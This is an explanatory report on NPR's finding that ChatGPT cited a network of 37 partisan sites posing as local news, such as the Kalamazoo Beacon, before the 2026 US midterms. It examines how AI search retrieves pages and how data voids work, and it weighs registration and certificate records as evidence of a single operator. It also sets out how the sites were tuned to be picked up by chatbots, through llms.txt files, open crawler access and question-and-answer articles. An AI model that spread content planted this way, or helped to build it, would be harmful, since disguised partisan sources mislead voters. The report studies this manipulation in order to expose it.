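# NPR's investigation of 37 websites, some posing as local news, that ChatGPT cited before the 2026 midterms

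## What did NPR report, and what background does it need?

On October 30, 2026, four days before the US midterm elections, the public broadcaster NPR reported that OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, repeatedly cited websites that looked like local news outlets when NPR asked it about competitive races for the House of Representatives. The websites promoted Democratic candidates and belonged to a network of 37 that VisionHeight, a digital security firm, had identified and grouped together. NPR reviewed the sites, put questions to ChatGPT, to Google's chatbot Gemini and to Google search, and tried to find out who had built the sites. About half of ChatGPT's answers cited at least one article from the network. NPR could not establish who ran it.

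All the findings attributed here to NPR and VisionHeight come second-hand from Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News That Promote Democratic House Candidates* (2026), a summary published the day after NPR's article. VisionHeight grouped the sites, and NPR tested the chatbot. A mistake in the grouping would carry over into NPR's count of citations to the network, but it would not change which sites ChatGPT linked to.

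Ten of the 37 sites posed as local news outlets, each promoting a single Democrat in a competitive House race. One was the Kalamazoo Beacon, in Michigan. Other sites in the network promoted more candidates, mostly Democrats, for offices as low as city council. Partisan groups in the United States had already published imitation local newspapers for years, but chatbots that search the web and answer questions about candidates are more recent.

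### How a web page gets into a chatbot's answer

In 2024 most chatbots declined to answer the majority of questions about news and politics. A year later they answered every prompt in an audit by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, according to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025). They had also started searching the web and citing sources. Over the same period, the share of their answers about news that contained false information rose from 18% to 35%.

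In AI search, a chatbot searches the web and writes an answer from the pages it finds. A voter might ask, as NPR did in one of its tests, which House candidates in Michigan's 4th Congressional District care about affordability. The chatbot's software turns the question into one or more search queries, perhaps the district's name with "candidates" and "affordability", and runs them against an index, a catalogue of pages that programs called crawlers have already fetched. The software takes a few pages from the ranked results and passes their text to the language model along with the question. The model writes its answer from this material, and the voter sees the answer with links attached as citations. When NPR asked this question, ChatGPT cited the Kalamazoo Beacon.

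To appear in a chatbot's answer, a page must first rank high enough in the search index and then be among the few pages passed to the model. Neither step necessarily includes a check on who owns the page. In a September 2026 Politico Magazine article, excerpted in Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026), NewsGuard's analysts complained that consumer chatbots draw on much of the internet regardless of how reliable the source is.

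A conventional search engine shows a list of outlets, and the reader decides which to open. AI search tools "parse and repackage information themselves", as the Columbia Journalism Review put it when its partner, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism, tested eight of them. The chatbot writes the answer in its own even tone, and the outlet's name appears only as a link beside the text. The Tow Center also found that the tools were generally bad at declining questions they could not answer accurately, so they tend to give an answer even when search results are sparse.

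Web pages can also influence a chatbot through training. Before a company releases a language model, it trains the model on very large amounts of text, much of it from the open web. Each page has a tiny effect on the associations the model learns, months before anyone asks a question, and training leaves no link to the page. A page that turns up in a live search can shape an answer soon after it goes online, and the citation shows that the search found it. According to VisionHeight's data, the network's sites were created on September 15, about five weeks before NPR ran its test on October 22 and 23, which suggests that the links to them came from live search.

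Observers do not always separate the effects of training data from those of search. In March 2025 NewsGuard reported that chatbots repeated claims from "Pravda", a Moscow-based network of about 150 sites that had published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* attributes this to training data. Alethea, a company that sells tools against influence operations, attributes it to search, because repeating a claim across hundreds of domains makes a search more likely to return one of them. Both explanations may be true of Pravda, but the second fits the 37 American sites much better. This matters because a company can drop a site from its search results without retraining a model.

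### Data voids

A publisher can appear in an answer with less effort when there is little else to find on the subject. A data void is a subject with so little authoritative material online that a few pages can dominate the results.

The web may have little on a first-time city council candidate beyond an official list of candidates, a short campaign page, and perhaps a questionnaire from a civic group. Almost no page will say where the candidate stands on housing costs. If someone publishes a dozen articles on the candidate's positions, including one on housing, a chatbot searching for an answer to a voter's housing question will find that article first, because hardly any other pages address it. A dozen articles about a presidential nominee would be hard to find among thousands of news reports. NPR's small sample fits this pattern. The network's Wolverine State Report covered five of the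 Michigan city council candidates NPR asked about, and ChatGPT cited the site for all five.

House candidates get more coverage than that, especially in competitive districts. But even when a candidate is well covered, there can be a void around a specific question. For example, there may be no page that directly addresses how much the candidate cares about affordability. Anyone who writes one has little competition for that query, and it makes sense for a search system to rank a close match highly.

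Several tests suggest that chatbots struggle with subjects that have little online coverage. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) noted that they often have trouble with breaking stories, when little information is online yet. CyberScoop reported on a 2026 study in which ChatGPT gave incomplete lists of the candidates in primaries for governor 88.9% of the time. Candidates for governor are not obscure, and states publish official lists of them, so a shortage of material cannot fully explain the omissions. The States United Democracy Center tested ChatGPT and Google's AI on common voter questions in 2026 and found that they directed voters to the state's official election website less than half the time, so answers can leave out an authoritative source even when one exists.

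In a September 2026 audit, NewsGuard analysts asked seven chatbots about candidates and issues in the midterm campaign and collected 168 answers. Of these, 48.2% cited at least one partisan site that presented itself as local news. ChatGPT had the highest rate, at 70.8%. Only one answer mentioned that such a source was partisan. The analysts based their questions on recent coverage from 12 such sites, six on the left and six on the right, so the audit measures how often chatbots cite these sites when they have relevant coverage. An ordinary voter would encounter them much less often. Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of the answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. The analysts thought this was probably because the progressive sites posted far more, which would fit the idea that publishing more helps a site fill gaps in coverage.

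The decline of local newspapers widens those gaps. A 2023 Northwestern University study, cited in AFP's *Phony 'news' portals surpass US newspaper sites, researchers say* (2024), found that 204 of some 3,000 US counties had no local news outlet. More than two newspapers were closing each week, and the country had lost almost two-thirds of its newspaper journalists since 2005.

### Local-news lookalikes on the right and the left

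A local-news lookalike is a politically motivated website that presents itself as an independent local news outlet. Researchers often call such sites "pink slime", after a cheap filler used in ground beef. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism school, told Interlochen Public Radio that they have existed since before 2016 (*Michigan’s newest newsrooms are AI machines built on others’ reporting*, 2026).

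The largest network, Metric Media, is conservative. *Micro-Targeted Pseudo-Local News*, a 2026 analysis of the network, recounts that the Columbia Journalism Review described about 450 linked sites in late 2019 that mixed algorithmically generated stories with conservative political content, and that their number had nearly tripled by mid-2020. The filler, much of it accurate local statistics or events, makes a site look like a working newsroom and its political articles look like news reporting. Interlochen Public Radio reports that Metric Media has an estimated 1,200 sites, which are used to attack opponents, promote right-wing candidates and advance the interests of advocacy groups and corporate clients. Before the 2022 midterms, the Tow Center found that websites attacking Illinois's Democratic governor, J.B. Pritzker, shared a server with other sites in the network, and Columbia Journalism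 Review reported that a political action committee had paid for the attack sites. Metric Media was still active in 2026. *How ‘Pink Slime’ Publishers Are Weaponizing FOIA* (Green, 2026) describes one of its Wisconsin sites filing a public records request and asking for the fee waiver that agencies typically reserve for the press.

Democratic operatives took up the method on a smaller scale. In October 2022 Axios' *National Democrats mimic news sites to influence voters in Colorado* reported that at least 51 locally branded sites had appeared since the previous year, including the Mile High Sentinel and the Southern Colorado Times. The sites shared a template of aggregated local and national news, some sports and attractions, and a heavy slant towards Democrats. All were registered to Local Report Inc., a Florida company, but their mastheads pointed to the American Independent, a progressive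 outlet in Washington. Campaigns then quoted the sites in their advertisements, which made party attacks look like newspaper reporting. In 2024 Columbia Journalism Review's *Star Spangled Media petitioned lawmakers for press status* described another quasi-local outlet, which promoted Democrats in lower-profile races in districts that a liberal dark-money group was targeting. Its operators had sought the news media's exception from campaign finance rules.

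By 2026, partisan sites that looked like local news outlets were covering the same races from both sides. Columbia Journalism Review's *Ohio midterms prove “pink slime” news is bipartisan*, published on November 12, counted more than 60 such sites in Ohio that belonged to partisan networks. When the Republican candidate for governor released a video ad featuring his opponent's estranged mother, the Buckeye Bulletin, which the Los Angeles Times connected to a conservative donor group in California, paid to promote it on Facebook. TiffinOhio.net, whose founder had worked on Democratic campaigns, ran stories about the Republican backlash against the ad.

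NewsGuard has counted lookalikes across the country for several years. The comparison with daily newspapers comes from Northwestern University's figures.

| Date of count | Lookalikes identified | Daily newspapers |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | 1,202 | 1,230 |
| June 2024 | 1,265 | 1,213 (as of 2023) |
| October 2026 | nearly 1,200 | under 1,000 |

The first row comes from NewsGuard (2022) and the second from NewsGuard's *Sad Milestone* (2024). Both numbers in the third come from Demokraatti's *Poliittiset mainossivustot hämäävät USA-välivaalien äänestäjiä* (2026), a Finnish article that draws on AFP and also reports that NewsGuard had found about twenty new sites in 2026. The article says the number of lookalikes has grown quickly in recent years, but these counts don't show that. The total in 2026 was about the same as in 2022 and lower than in 2024, so more sites must have dropped out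 of the count than entered it after 2024. The ratio changed because newspapers disappeared.

The totals also combine different kinds of sites. The 2024 figure included 167 Russian disinformation sites but excluded imitations without a political purpose. One example of such imitations is Prism, a startup that in 2026 ran more than 200 AI-generated hobby and local news sites to earn advertising revenue. Mahadevan counts Prism as pink slime, but it would not meet NewsGuard's definition, which requires a tie to a partisan group or a hostile government. Prism does show how cheap it has become to run such sites, since the company has four employees, according to LinkedIn.

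A network of 37 sites is small by historical standards, and its disguise is familiar. Patrick Warren of Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub told NPR of disguised advertising in general, "There's nothing new under the sun." The way such sites reach readers has changed more. Earlier lookalikes relied heavily on social media. The Republican-linked One Nation and the American Independent together spent more than $800,000 on Facebook and Instagram promotion in the first eight months of 2026, according to NewsGuard. AI search can show voters an article that nobody paid to promote, which leaves journalists without the advertising records they have used to trace owners.

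### The election and the audience

On November 3, 2026, voters were to fill all 435 House seats, about a third of the Senate, and many state and local offices. Republicans had won 220 House seats in 2024, two more than a majority requires, so a few competitive districts could decide which party controlled the House for the second half of Donald Trump's term. The ten candidate news sites were all about competitive districts.

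It is much less clear how many voters might have encountered the network through a chatbot. Roughly a quarter of American adults use chatbots daily, according to ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026). Fewer use them for news: 13% of adults said they did in a February 2026 Pew Research Center survey, cited in Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026). NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* reported an estimate of 650,000 prompts about politics a week, mainly through ChatGPT and Google's AI. Evertune, an AI-marketing platform, produced the estimate in research commissioned by a Democratic-aligned public relations firm, and both companies have an interest in a large number. Even so, the estimate is modest. Spread evenly across House districts, it would come to about 1,500 prompts per district each week on all political subjects, and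 only some of those would be about the local House race.

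## What were the 37 sites, and which candidates did they promote?

Ten of the sites posed as local news outlets, each focused on a different House Democrat. Each of those Democrats also had a second site, which carried opinion articles urging people to vote for the candidate. Bot Mutiny also mentions state-level sites. The network promoted candidates for state and local office too, including some for nonpartisan posts such as judgeships. Ballots usually don't list parties for those posts, so voters who normally follow party lines have more reason to look the candidates up.

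These categories do not fully account for the 37 sites. The 37 include the ten candidate news sites, but Bot Mutiny's summary does not make clear whether they also include the ten opinion sites. If they do, 17 sites remain for state-level coverage and anything else; otherwise 27 remain, and the network and the opinion sites total 47.

The news and opinion articles about a candidate appeared on different sites, whereas newspapers separate the two but publish them under one name. A voter or chatbot could easily treat the sites as independent sources that happened to favour the same person.

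### The Kalamazoo Beacon

The Kalamazoo Beacon is the only candidate news site that Bot Mutiny describes in any detail. Its self-description reads "Reporting on Kalamazoo, southwest Michigan, and the issues shaping lakeshore communities." NPR found 16 stories there, all about Sean McCann, the Democratic candidate in Michigan's 4th Congressional District. They covered his policy positions and state legislative record.

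Kalamazoo is about 40 miles inland, so the lakeshore is a slightly odd subject for a newspaper named after the city. It makes more sense as part of the 4th district, which includes Kalamazoo, Battle Creek and parts of the Lake Michigan shore (Dwyer, 2026, *Sean McCann defeats incumbent Congressman Bill Huizenga in 4th District*). A regional outlet could have used the same words, but they match the district where McCann was running quite closely.

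The city has real newsrooms. The public radio station WMUK and the commercial station WKZO both covered the race, and the Kalamazoo Gazette still employs journalists. On September 3, *Last printed edition of Kalamazoo Gazette, seven other papers* (Arney, 2026) reported that the Gazette's owner would stop printing it and seven other Michigan newspapers after December 6 and continue online. Whoever built the network set up its sites 12 days after that report. Nothing connects the two events, but readers who knew that their newspaper was moving online might have found an unfamiliar online title less strange. Because the city has real newsrooms, the Beacon did not depend on a general shortage of local news; a data void around a particular question would have been enough.

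The Beacon had none of the local filler that Metric Media's sites use, so anyone who browsed it would have found story after story about one politician. But a chatbot's search retrieves individual articles, and the rest of the site may have little effect on which ones it picks. The operator (whoever registered, built and published the sites) may have skipped the filler because the sites were meant mainly for chatbots. A lack of time before the election would explain it equally well.

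### The Wolverine State Report

The Wolverine State Report is named after Michigan's nickname. It resembled an ordinary news site more than the Beacon did because it covered several city council candidates. Bot Mutiny doesn't name the candidates or their cities.

It is also unclear how NPR classified the Wolverine State Report. Its name and range of subjects suggest a state-level site. But ChatGPT cited it for all five council candidates, while NPR counted only two answers that cited state-level sites and put the other 17 under sites posing as local news. NPR may have counted the site among those posing as local news, in which case more than ten of the 37 sites did so. Or a single answer may have covered several council candidates, or NPR may have counted these answers separately.

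### The House candidates

McCann is a state senator who campaigned as a bipartisan problem-solver, according to the Associated Press's *Democrat Sean McCann wins election to U.S. House* (2026). His opponent, Bill Huizenga, was an eight-term Republican. The district had long been safe for Huizenga, but the Washington Examiner's *Democrat Sean McCann ousts Bill Huizenga* described the 2026 race as a toss-up.

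The network also promoted JoAnna Mendoza, who told NPR that she was not behind the sites. Mendoza ran against Juan Ciscomani, a two-term Republican, in Arizona's 6th Congressional District. The Associated Press's *Democrat JoAnna Mendoza wins election to U.S. House* (2026) describes her as a retired Marine drill instructor and former congressional aide who relied heavily on her biography, including her upbringing as the daughter of farmworkers. The district borders Mexico and has often changed hands in close races.

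Bot Mutiny does not name the other eight House candidates, their districts or their opponents. McCann and Mendoza were both challenging sitting Republicans. If the other eight were also challengers, the operator was concentrating on seats Democrats could gain, but if some were incumbents, it was also trying to defend seats the party already held.

The difference also matters for AI search, because a challenger usually has a shorter public record than a sitting member of Congress and so leaves more data voids. McCann's record in the state legislature would have narrowed this gap somewhat, but the Beacon's articles were partly about that record and could compete with older coverage of it.

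### False claims and a false identity

Smith (2026), writing on the conservative blog Legal Insurrection, used the label "fake news sites" in the title *ChatGPT Caught Citing Fake News Sites Boosting Democrats*. The label can mean sites that publish false stories or sites that falsely present themselves as news organisations. NPR's findings support the second meaning. Most of the sites were openly partisan and linked to outside sources that readers could check, such as congressional voting records. Bot Mutiny reports no invented event, quotation or vote in any of the articles. Smith's complaint about the Beacon also concerns the kind of publication it was, since readers would expect something with that name to cover more than one congressional candidate.

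None of this shows that the articles were accurate. Bot Mutiny does not describe a systematic fact-check of them. VisionHeight suspected that the operator had used AI to fill out the material, and AI-written text can contain unintended errors. The links to voting records can confirm how a member of Congress voted, but an article may still misrepresent what the vote was about. Neither McCann nor Mendoza had served in Congress, so any such links on their sites must have led to other people's votes, most likely those of their Republican opponents.

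Most of the sites were openly partisan, but that could be true even if all ten candidate news sites had hidden their purpose, since those ten make up only about a quarter of the network. Nearly all of ChatGPT's citations to the network went to sites posing as local news, so the openness of the other sites may have done little for people who followed those links. A site can also make its political preference obvious without telling readers who publishes it.

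*Soros-Funded Fake News Site Falsely Identified Abdul El-Sayed as 'Veteran' in Mailer* (Anderson and Goodman, 2026), an article for a conservative news site, describes a publication mailed to Michigan voters in the summer of 2026. The Michigan Independent looked like a nonpartisan local newspaper and mixed articles promoting Democrats with recipes. One headline called Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic nominee for the Senate, a veteran, although he never served in the military. Like the Beacon, the Michigan Independent had a misleading appearance, but it was known to belong to the American Independent, the progressive organisation behind the Colorado lookalikes of 2022. Readers could therefore find out who was responsible for the error and ask for a correction. The Beacon's publisher remains unknown, although no false claim in it has come to light.

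An article with a hidden sponsor can mislead people even if every sentence in it is true. During the 2022 campaign, the Tow Center found that Metric Media's network had received at least $1.6 million from three political action committees and had published articles boosting candidates those committees supported, Columbia Journalism Review reported. Readers of such an article are likely to assume that an editor weighed the candidate's strengths against the weaknesses and the opponent's record, when the facts were selected to help a campaign. When NPR asked about the 37 sites, Renée DiResta, a Georgetown University researcher who studies online influence campaigns, said it made sense for campaigns and their allies to adapt their message to chatbots, but that it was deceptive to pretend to be a news outlet.

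A one-sided source also causes a problem when a chatbot uses it to compare candidates. ChatGPT told NPR that McCann had the most detailed published plan on affordability. The Beacon's articles could show how detailed McCann's plan was, but not whether it was more detailed than Huizenga's, because the site did not report on Huizenga's positions in the same way. A chatbot would have to look elsewhere for those, and if it found little, the candidate with a dedicated website would look stronger.

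### The results

Both of the named House candidates won. The Associated Press called Michigan's 4th district for McCann on November 4, when he led Huizenga 50.1% to 43.3% with 97% of the vote counted, according to the Washington Examiner. No Democrat had won there in more than 90 years, as Spidel (2026) noted in *Sean McCann flips Michigan's 4th US House district blue*. The Associated Press called Mendoza's race on November 5, when she had 53% of the vote and led Ciscomani by about eight percentage points, according to Singer (2026) in *Democrat JoAnna Mendoza wins CD6, unseating incumbent Juan Ciscomani*.

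These results cannot show whether the sites had an effect. Carranza (2026) reported in *Mendoza unseats Ciscomani in Arizona House race* that Democrats did well across the country and Republicans lost control of Congress. Michigan's Republican House delegation fell to four, its smallest since 1884, according to Arney (2026) in *State Senator Sean McCann knocks off incumbent Republican Congressman Bill Huizenga*. A swing of that size would have helped McCann and Mendoza even without the websites.

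The sites' effect is also hard to judge because the operator picked races that were already competitive, in which a Democrat had a good chance from the start. Even ten wins out of ten would have to be compared with results in similar districts without such sites, and only two of the ten districts have been named.

Many other things influenced the race. Late in the campaign, McCann won the endorsement of Phil Tanis, a Republican former mayor of Holland, Michigan, who had run against Huizenga in the primary. The Washington Examiner also pointed to McCann's strong fundraising and to economic conditions that hurt Republicans. No one can tell from the vote totals how much each of these influences mattered, let alone how much a website with 16 articles did.

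Based on a rough calculation, chatbot answers are unlikely to have decided the Michigan race. Arney gave an early figure of about 6,500 votes for McCann's lead. The final lead must be larger if the later percentages are right, because the two candidates received more than 114,000 votes in Kalamazoo County alone, where a 6.8-point lead would be about 7,800 votes. For the sites to account for even a 6,500-vote lead, they would have had to persuade about 3,250 people to switch from Huizenga to McCann. At the estimated 1,500 or so political prompts per district each week, an average district would have produced about 10,500 in the seven weeks between the creation of the sites and the election. Nearly one in three of those prompts would have had to change somebody's vote, although many must have been about other subjects. A competitive district probably generates more prompts than average, and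 some voters may have found the Beacon without a chatbot, but neither seems likely to make up the difference.

A shift of a few dozen or a few hundred votes is easier to imagine. It would not be visible in a House result, but it could decide a city council seat, where fewer people vote and voters know less about the candidates. The Wolverine State Report's coverage therefore had a better chance of affecting an outcome than the Beacon's did. Testing that would require at least the names of the five council candidates and the margins in their races.

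## What evidence ties the sites to one operator?

NPR found several signs that the 37 sites had the same operator, according to Bot Mutiny. The most precise is that all the sites were set up on September 15, 2026, and all but one of their domain names were registered within eight minutes. The sites also shared unusual technical features and repeated almost the same sentences. Together, these signs make a single operator very likely, but they are much weaker evidence about who paid.

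### What the public records contain

A domain name is a website's address. Customers buy one through a registrar, such as GoDaddy or Namecheap, which passes the order to a registry, the organisation that keeps the master list for an ending such as .com. Anyone can look up the registry's entry for free and see the time the name was created, its expiry date, its registrar and its nameservers, the computers that direct visitors to the site.

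Until 2018 the public entry usually gave the customer's name, postal address and email as well. Most registrars now remove these details or replace them with a privacy service's. A court can order a registrar to hand over the customer's account and payment records, but a reporter cannot. Privacy services do not hide the time of registration. DomainTools' *Doppelgänger / RRN Disinformation Infrastructure Ecosystem 2026* (2026) examined 48 domains from a Russian influence campaign and found that the operators had hidden their details on almost all of them, but the registration times were still visible and fell within short periods.

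Digital certificates leave a second trace. A website needs one to offer encrypted connections, and browsers warn visitors about sites without one. A company or nonprofit called a certificate authority checks that the applicant controls the domain, then issues the certificate as a dated file. The main browsers accept a certificate only if it appears in public logs, which anyone can search and nobody can edit without detection. A log entry lists the domain names the certificate covers, the authority that issued it and its dates. The most common kind of certificate does not name the site's owner.

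People often buy a domain name and leave it unused for years, so the registration date may be much older than the website. A new certificate, however, usually means someone is getting a site ready.

### Thirty-six registrations in eight minutes

Thirty-six registrations in eight minutes is about one every 13 seconds, too fast for anyone to fill in a separate order form for each. Registering names this quickly takes no special skill, because registrars let customers order many at once, and a short script would also work. The list of names must have been ready beforehand. Whoever placed the orders had probably already chosen the candidates and thought of a local-sounding title for each, so the planning began before September 15.

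It is very hard to believe that unrelated people registered 36 sites promoting candidates within eight minutes. *The 2026 U.S. Midterms Have a Cyber Problem*, by the security company Check Point, counted about 1,140 new domains with "election" in the name and 4,010 with "vote" between April 13 and May 14. That is roughly 160 a day, or slightly less than one every eight minutes. The comparison is loose, since the network's known titles contain neither word and the pace may have picked up before the election. But even at ten times the spring rate, buyers of all kinds would have registered only about nine such domains in eight minutes.

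This assumes that VisionHeight did not use registration times to choose the sites. If its analysts found a few sites by their content and then looked for other domains registered in the same eight minutes, their search would have created some of the clustering. The evidence would then be weaker, but it would still support a single operator, because the hundreds of domains registered worldwide in any eight minutes would not normally include three dozen sites about American candidates by chance.

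Sites discovered later could better test whether there was a single operator. *The next election influence campaign will target your AI chatbot* (Johnson, 2026), an article on the cybersecurity news site CyberScoop, says VisionHeight's original report, published on October 14, covered 37 sites in six states. By the next day, Nitsan Daniel, the firm's co-founder and chief technology officer, described an operation in at least 14 states with 460 pages of content. Each state usually had five or six sites, so 14 states would mean about 70 to 84 sites, roughly twice the original number. If the additional sites were also registered close together, and VisionHeight found them by their content, the case for a single operator would be considerably stronger. Neither Johnson nor Bot Mutiny gives their registration times.

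Bot Mutiny also gives no time for the one domain among the 37 that fell outside the window. It could have been an afterthought or a trial run before the main order. A trial run would be more useful to investigators, because operators can be careless at the start. In the Russian campaign, DomainTools found that the earliest work to set up the publishing software involved an email account linked to Yandex, a Russian internet company.

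### Two analysts and the same records

VisionHeight is an Israeli company that sells threat intelligence to corporate security teams. It advertises software that maps links between domains, certificates and server IP addresses, so analyzing the 37 sites was close to its usual work. The analysis was also good publicity for the product, which makes an outside check valuable.

Andreas Sjöstedt, a co-founder of the forensics firm Erebus, took no part in VisionHeight's research but also gathered registry and certificate data on the sites. A second person looking up the same domains would probably have noticed if VisionHeight had copied a date wrongly, mixed up time zones or exaggerated.

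The registry holds only one creation time for each domain, so Sjöstedt's lookup checked the same records VisionHeight had used. This makes it more certain that the domains were registered when VisionHeight said they were, but it adds no evidence about who registered them.

The certificate logs are somewhat more independent, because different organisations keep them and a mistake in the registry would not carry over. But a certificate and a registration from the same day may both come from the same afternoon's work, and the records would look the same whether that work was for one client or several. Sjöstedt could have tested more than the dates by finding the sites without VisionHeight's list, which would have shown whether another analyst would group the same sites together. Bot Mutiny does not explain how Sjöstedt chose the domains.

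### How investigators went beyond timing with Doppelganger

Doppelganger is a Russian campaign that imitates Western news sites. Nothing links it to the 37 American sites, but researchers used registration times in that case too, and their next steps show what stronger evidence looks like.

On September 4, 2024, the US Justice Department seized more than thirty of the campaign's domains. A month later, DFRLab's *Doppelganger websites persist one month following US government seizures* identified twelve replacements that had appeared within a day of the seizure. Some were registered minutes or seconds apart, and all but one used the same company, Namecheap. The new names matched the seized ones except for their endings, such as .cc or .so.

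DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council think tank, then looked for links that an unrelated imitator would be less likely to leave. The new sites used the same Google Analytics account numbers as their predecessors, so their visitor statistics went to the same accounts. The usernames on their publishing software were similar, including "author", "auth1", "aut1" and "aut01". Mail addresses for several sites redirected to another site in the group, and some pages still pointed to images and videos on the old domains.

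An imitator could have registered similar names on the same day to profit from the news of the seizure, but would have had little reason to send visitor statistics to the old operator's account. These links showed only that the same people ran the old and new sites. DFRLab relied on the Justice Department's case, which included a 277-page affidavit, and on earlier investigations to identify the organisations responsible as the Social Design Agency and ANO Dialog.

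Bot Mutiny does not mention any shared analytics account, username or server among the 37 sites. Shared nameservers would also be evidence of a single operator. DomainTools considers them better evidence than shared server addresses, because operators often move sites between servers without changing the nameserver settings. Shared nameservers would be weaker evidence if a large hosting company assigned the same ones to many customers.

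### What the sites had in common

All 37 sites had an llms.txt file, which lists a site's contents in plain text for AI systems. Alisha Ukani, a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Washington, told NPR that most websites do not have one. Its presence on all 37 sites is good but not conclusive evidence of a connection, because some website software generates the file automatically and unrelated operators may use the same software. The sites also explicitly allowed the crawlers of major AI companies, which many media sites block.

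Software is a less convincing explanation for the wording. Johnson reports that sentences such as "Candidate X is the stronger choice" appeared hundreds of times, with slight changes to fit housing, taxes or another issue. The sites also cited one another. To do so, unconnected publishers would have had to find each other's new websites within a few weeks and choose to cite them.

The sites were organised in much the same way from state to state. The Wolverine State Report in Michigan, the Peach State Bulletin in Georgia and the Tarheel State Report in North Carolina were all named after state nicknames. In each state, some sites presented themselves as news outlets and others as opinion or editorial sites. If that was true of the original six states, the 37 sites probably include the ten opinion sites that NPR described.

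The registration times and the shared features are stronger evidence together than either is alone. Two unrelated operators might use the same website software, but they would be unlikely to also register their domains within minutes of each other.

### A reseller or a contractor

The sites' setup date and content suggest that a bulk trader did not buy the 36 names registered within eight minutes and resell them to different people. The registration times alone cannot rule out resale, because a registry normally keeps a domain's original creation date after a sale. But all the sites were also set up on September 15, which would have left separate buyers only hours to find the names, pay for them and start building. Resale would also not explain why the sites published the same sentences and cited one another. And a trader seems unlikely to have speculated on a title like the Kalamazoo Beacon.

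A contractor with several clients fits the evidence much better. A political consultancy could have ordered all the domain names together, built the sites from one template and billed ten campaigns separately. There would still be one operator, but ten funders. The domains, files and wording would look the same if one donor had paid for all the sites.

One network can have several backers. *The Non-Profits and PACs*, from Columbia Journalism Review (CJR), showed this for Metric Media by analysing financial disclosures. The anti-Pritzker websites on Metric Media's server are an even closer parallel, since CJR reported that a committee called People Who Play by the Rules funded them.

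A single client can also pay for many sites without appearing on them. The Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites* describes 11 websites, each with its own identity, that the American firm Clock Tower X ran on behalf of Israel. According to the Quincy Institute's *Israel Is Paying Millions to Train AI Chatbots* (2026), the firm created such sites to influence chatbots under a $46.5 million contract with the Israeli government. The contract identifies the client, whereas technical records might have connected the sites only with one another and perhaps with the firm.

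Investigators of earlier Democratic sites posing as local news also had more evidence than registration times. Axios' *Democrats' swing-state local news ploy* (2022) found the same six writers' bylines on most or all of the sites in the American Independent's network. Columbia Journalism Review reported that a leaky advertising portal pointed to Star Spangled Media's dark-money ties. No comparable clue has emerged for the 37 sites.

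The timing slightly supports a single funder. Ten campaigns would probably not have hired the same contractor on the same day, whereas one organisation could have approved the whole list at once. But a contractor could also have collected orders over several weeks and then registered all the names together, or built the sites first and looked for clients afterwards. The operator may also have paid for the sites without any client, since 37 domain names at an ordinary price of $10 to $15 each would cost less than $600 a year.

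VisionHeight did not attribute the sites to anyone. Daniel told Johnson that who was behind them mattered less than how easily others, foreign or domestic, could copy the method.

### Did AI write the articles?

VisionHeight's report suggested that the operator may have used AI to fill out the material, because so many articles appeared in batches in September and October. If all 460 pages went up between September 15 and October 15, that would be about 15 a day in total. A few people could write that much without AI, especially if the pages were short and reused the same sentences. The Kalamazoo Beacon ran 16 stories over about six weeks, or fewer than three a week, which one person could write in their spare time.

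The batches are not strong evidence either, because they indicate only when someone uploaded the articles. A team could have spent weeks beforehand writing them or adapting the candidates' own policy pages. The repeated sentences suggest some automation, but a simple program that inserts a name and an issue into a fixed sentence could produce them without a language model.

A direct test for AI writing would examine the text. 404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results* describes such a test of three articles from the Hanover Institute, an unrelated site that also has an llms.txt file. Pangram, a tool that estimates whether AI wrote a text, classified all three as entirely AI-written apart from their bibliographies. Detectors can be wrong, and three articles are a small sample, but this is still better evidence of AI writing than a count of uploads.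 Neither Bot Mutiny nor Johnson reports a similar test of the 37 sites.

VisionHeight is probably still right that AI filled out the material, mainly because AI was the cheapest way to produce it in 2026. Interlochen Public Radio had already reported in July that Prism was using AI to rewrite local journalism in northern Michigan. Someone who needed hundreds of pages about candidates within weeks would have had little reason to pay writers for all of them. That would also be consistent with a person choosing the arguments or writing the first few articles, then using AI for the rest.

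If so, the number of sites is weak evidence of the size of the organisation behind them. *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude* (Werdmuller, 2026) discusses a Washington Post investigation of the Ballot Brief, an unrelated election site that one man, Ben Torres Ezrick, built with AI and controlled. ChatGPT cited it in 22% of its answers to the Post's election questions, and Microsoft's Copilot did so in 75%. The operator of the 37 sites could be a consultancy with a large staff or one person with a list of candidates and a few hundred dollars for domain names.

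## How were the sites made easy for chatbots to use?

Besides allowing AI crawlers and having llms.txt files, the network's sites ran many articles written as questions and answers, according to Bot Mutiny. NPR also found that the Kalamazoo Beacon labelled its articles as "news articles" in its source code. Someone who wanted chatbots to use a website might well do all of this, but research on AI search suggests that the permissions, files and label did little to help the sites, and that the articles' subjects mattered far more.

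### Permission for AI crawlers

A website can publish a robots.txt file that sets out which crawlers may fetch which pages. Site owners normally use it to admit or exclude AI crawlers, although Bot Mutiny does not specify where NPR found the permissions. The file affects the earliest stage of AI search, when crawlers fetch pages for the index. OpenAI gives separate names to the bots that collect pages for ChatGPT's search (OAI-SearchBot), fetch a page at a user's request (ChatGPT-User), and gather training data (GPTBot). An owner can therefore keep articles out of training and still leave them open to search.

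If robots.txt has no rule for a crawler, the crawler may fetch everything, so explicit permission usually changes nothing. It matters only where a broader rule would otherwise keep the crawler out. Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO*, read the robots.txt files of 569 startup websites in October. Of these, 467 mentioned no AI crawler and only three blocked an AI search crawler. As far as robots.txt goes, nearly all the startups were as open to ChatGPT's search as the network was, most without having done anything to allow it.

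Most of the 102 startups that named AI crawlers explicitly allowed them. Across the web, GPTBot is the AI crawler that sites most often explicitly allow, and also the one they most often explicitly block, according to *terms.txt* (2026).

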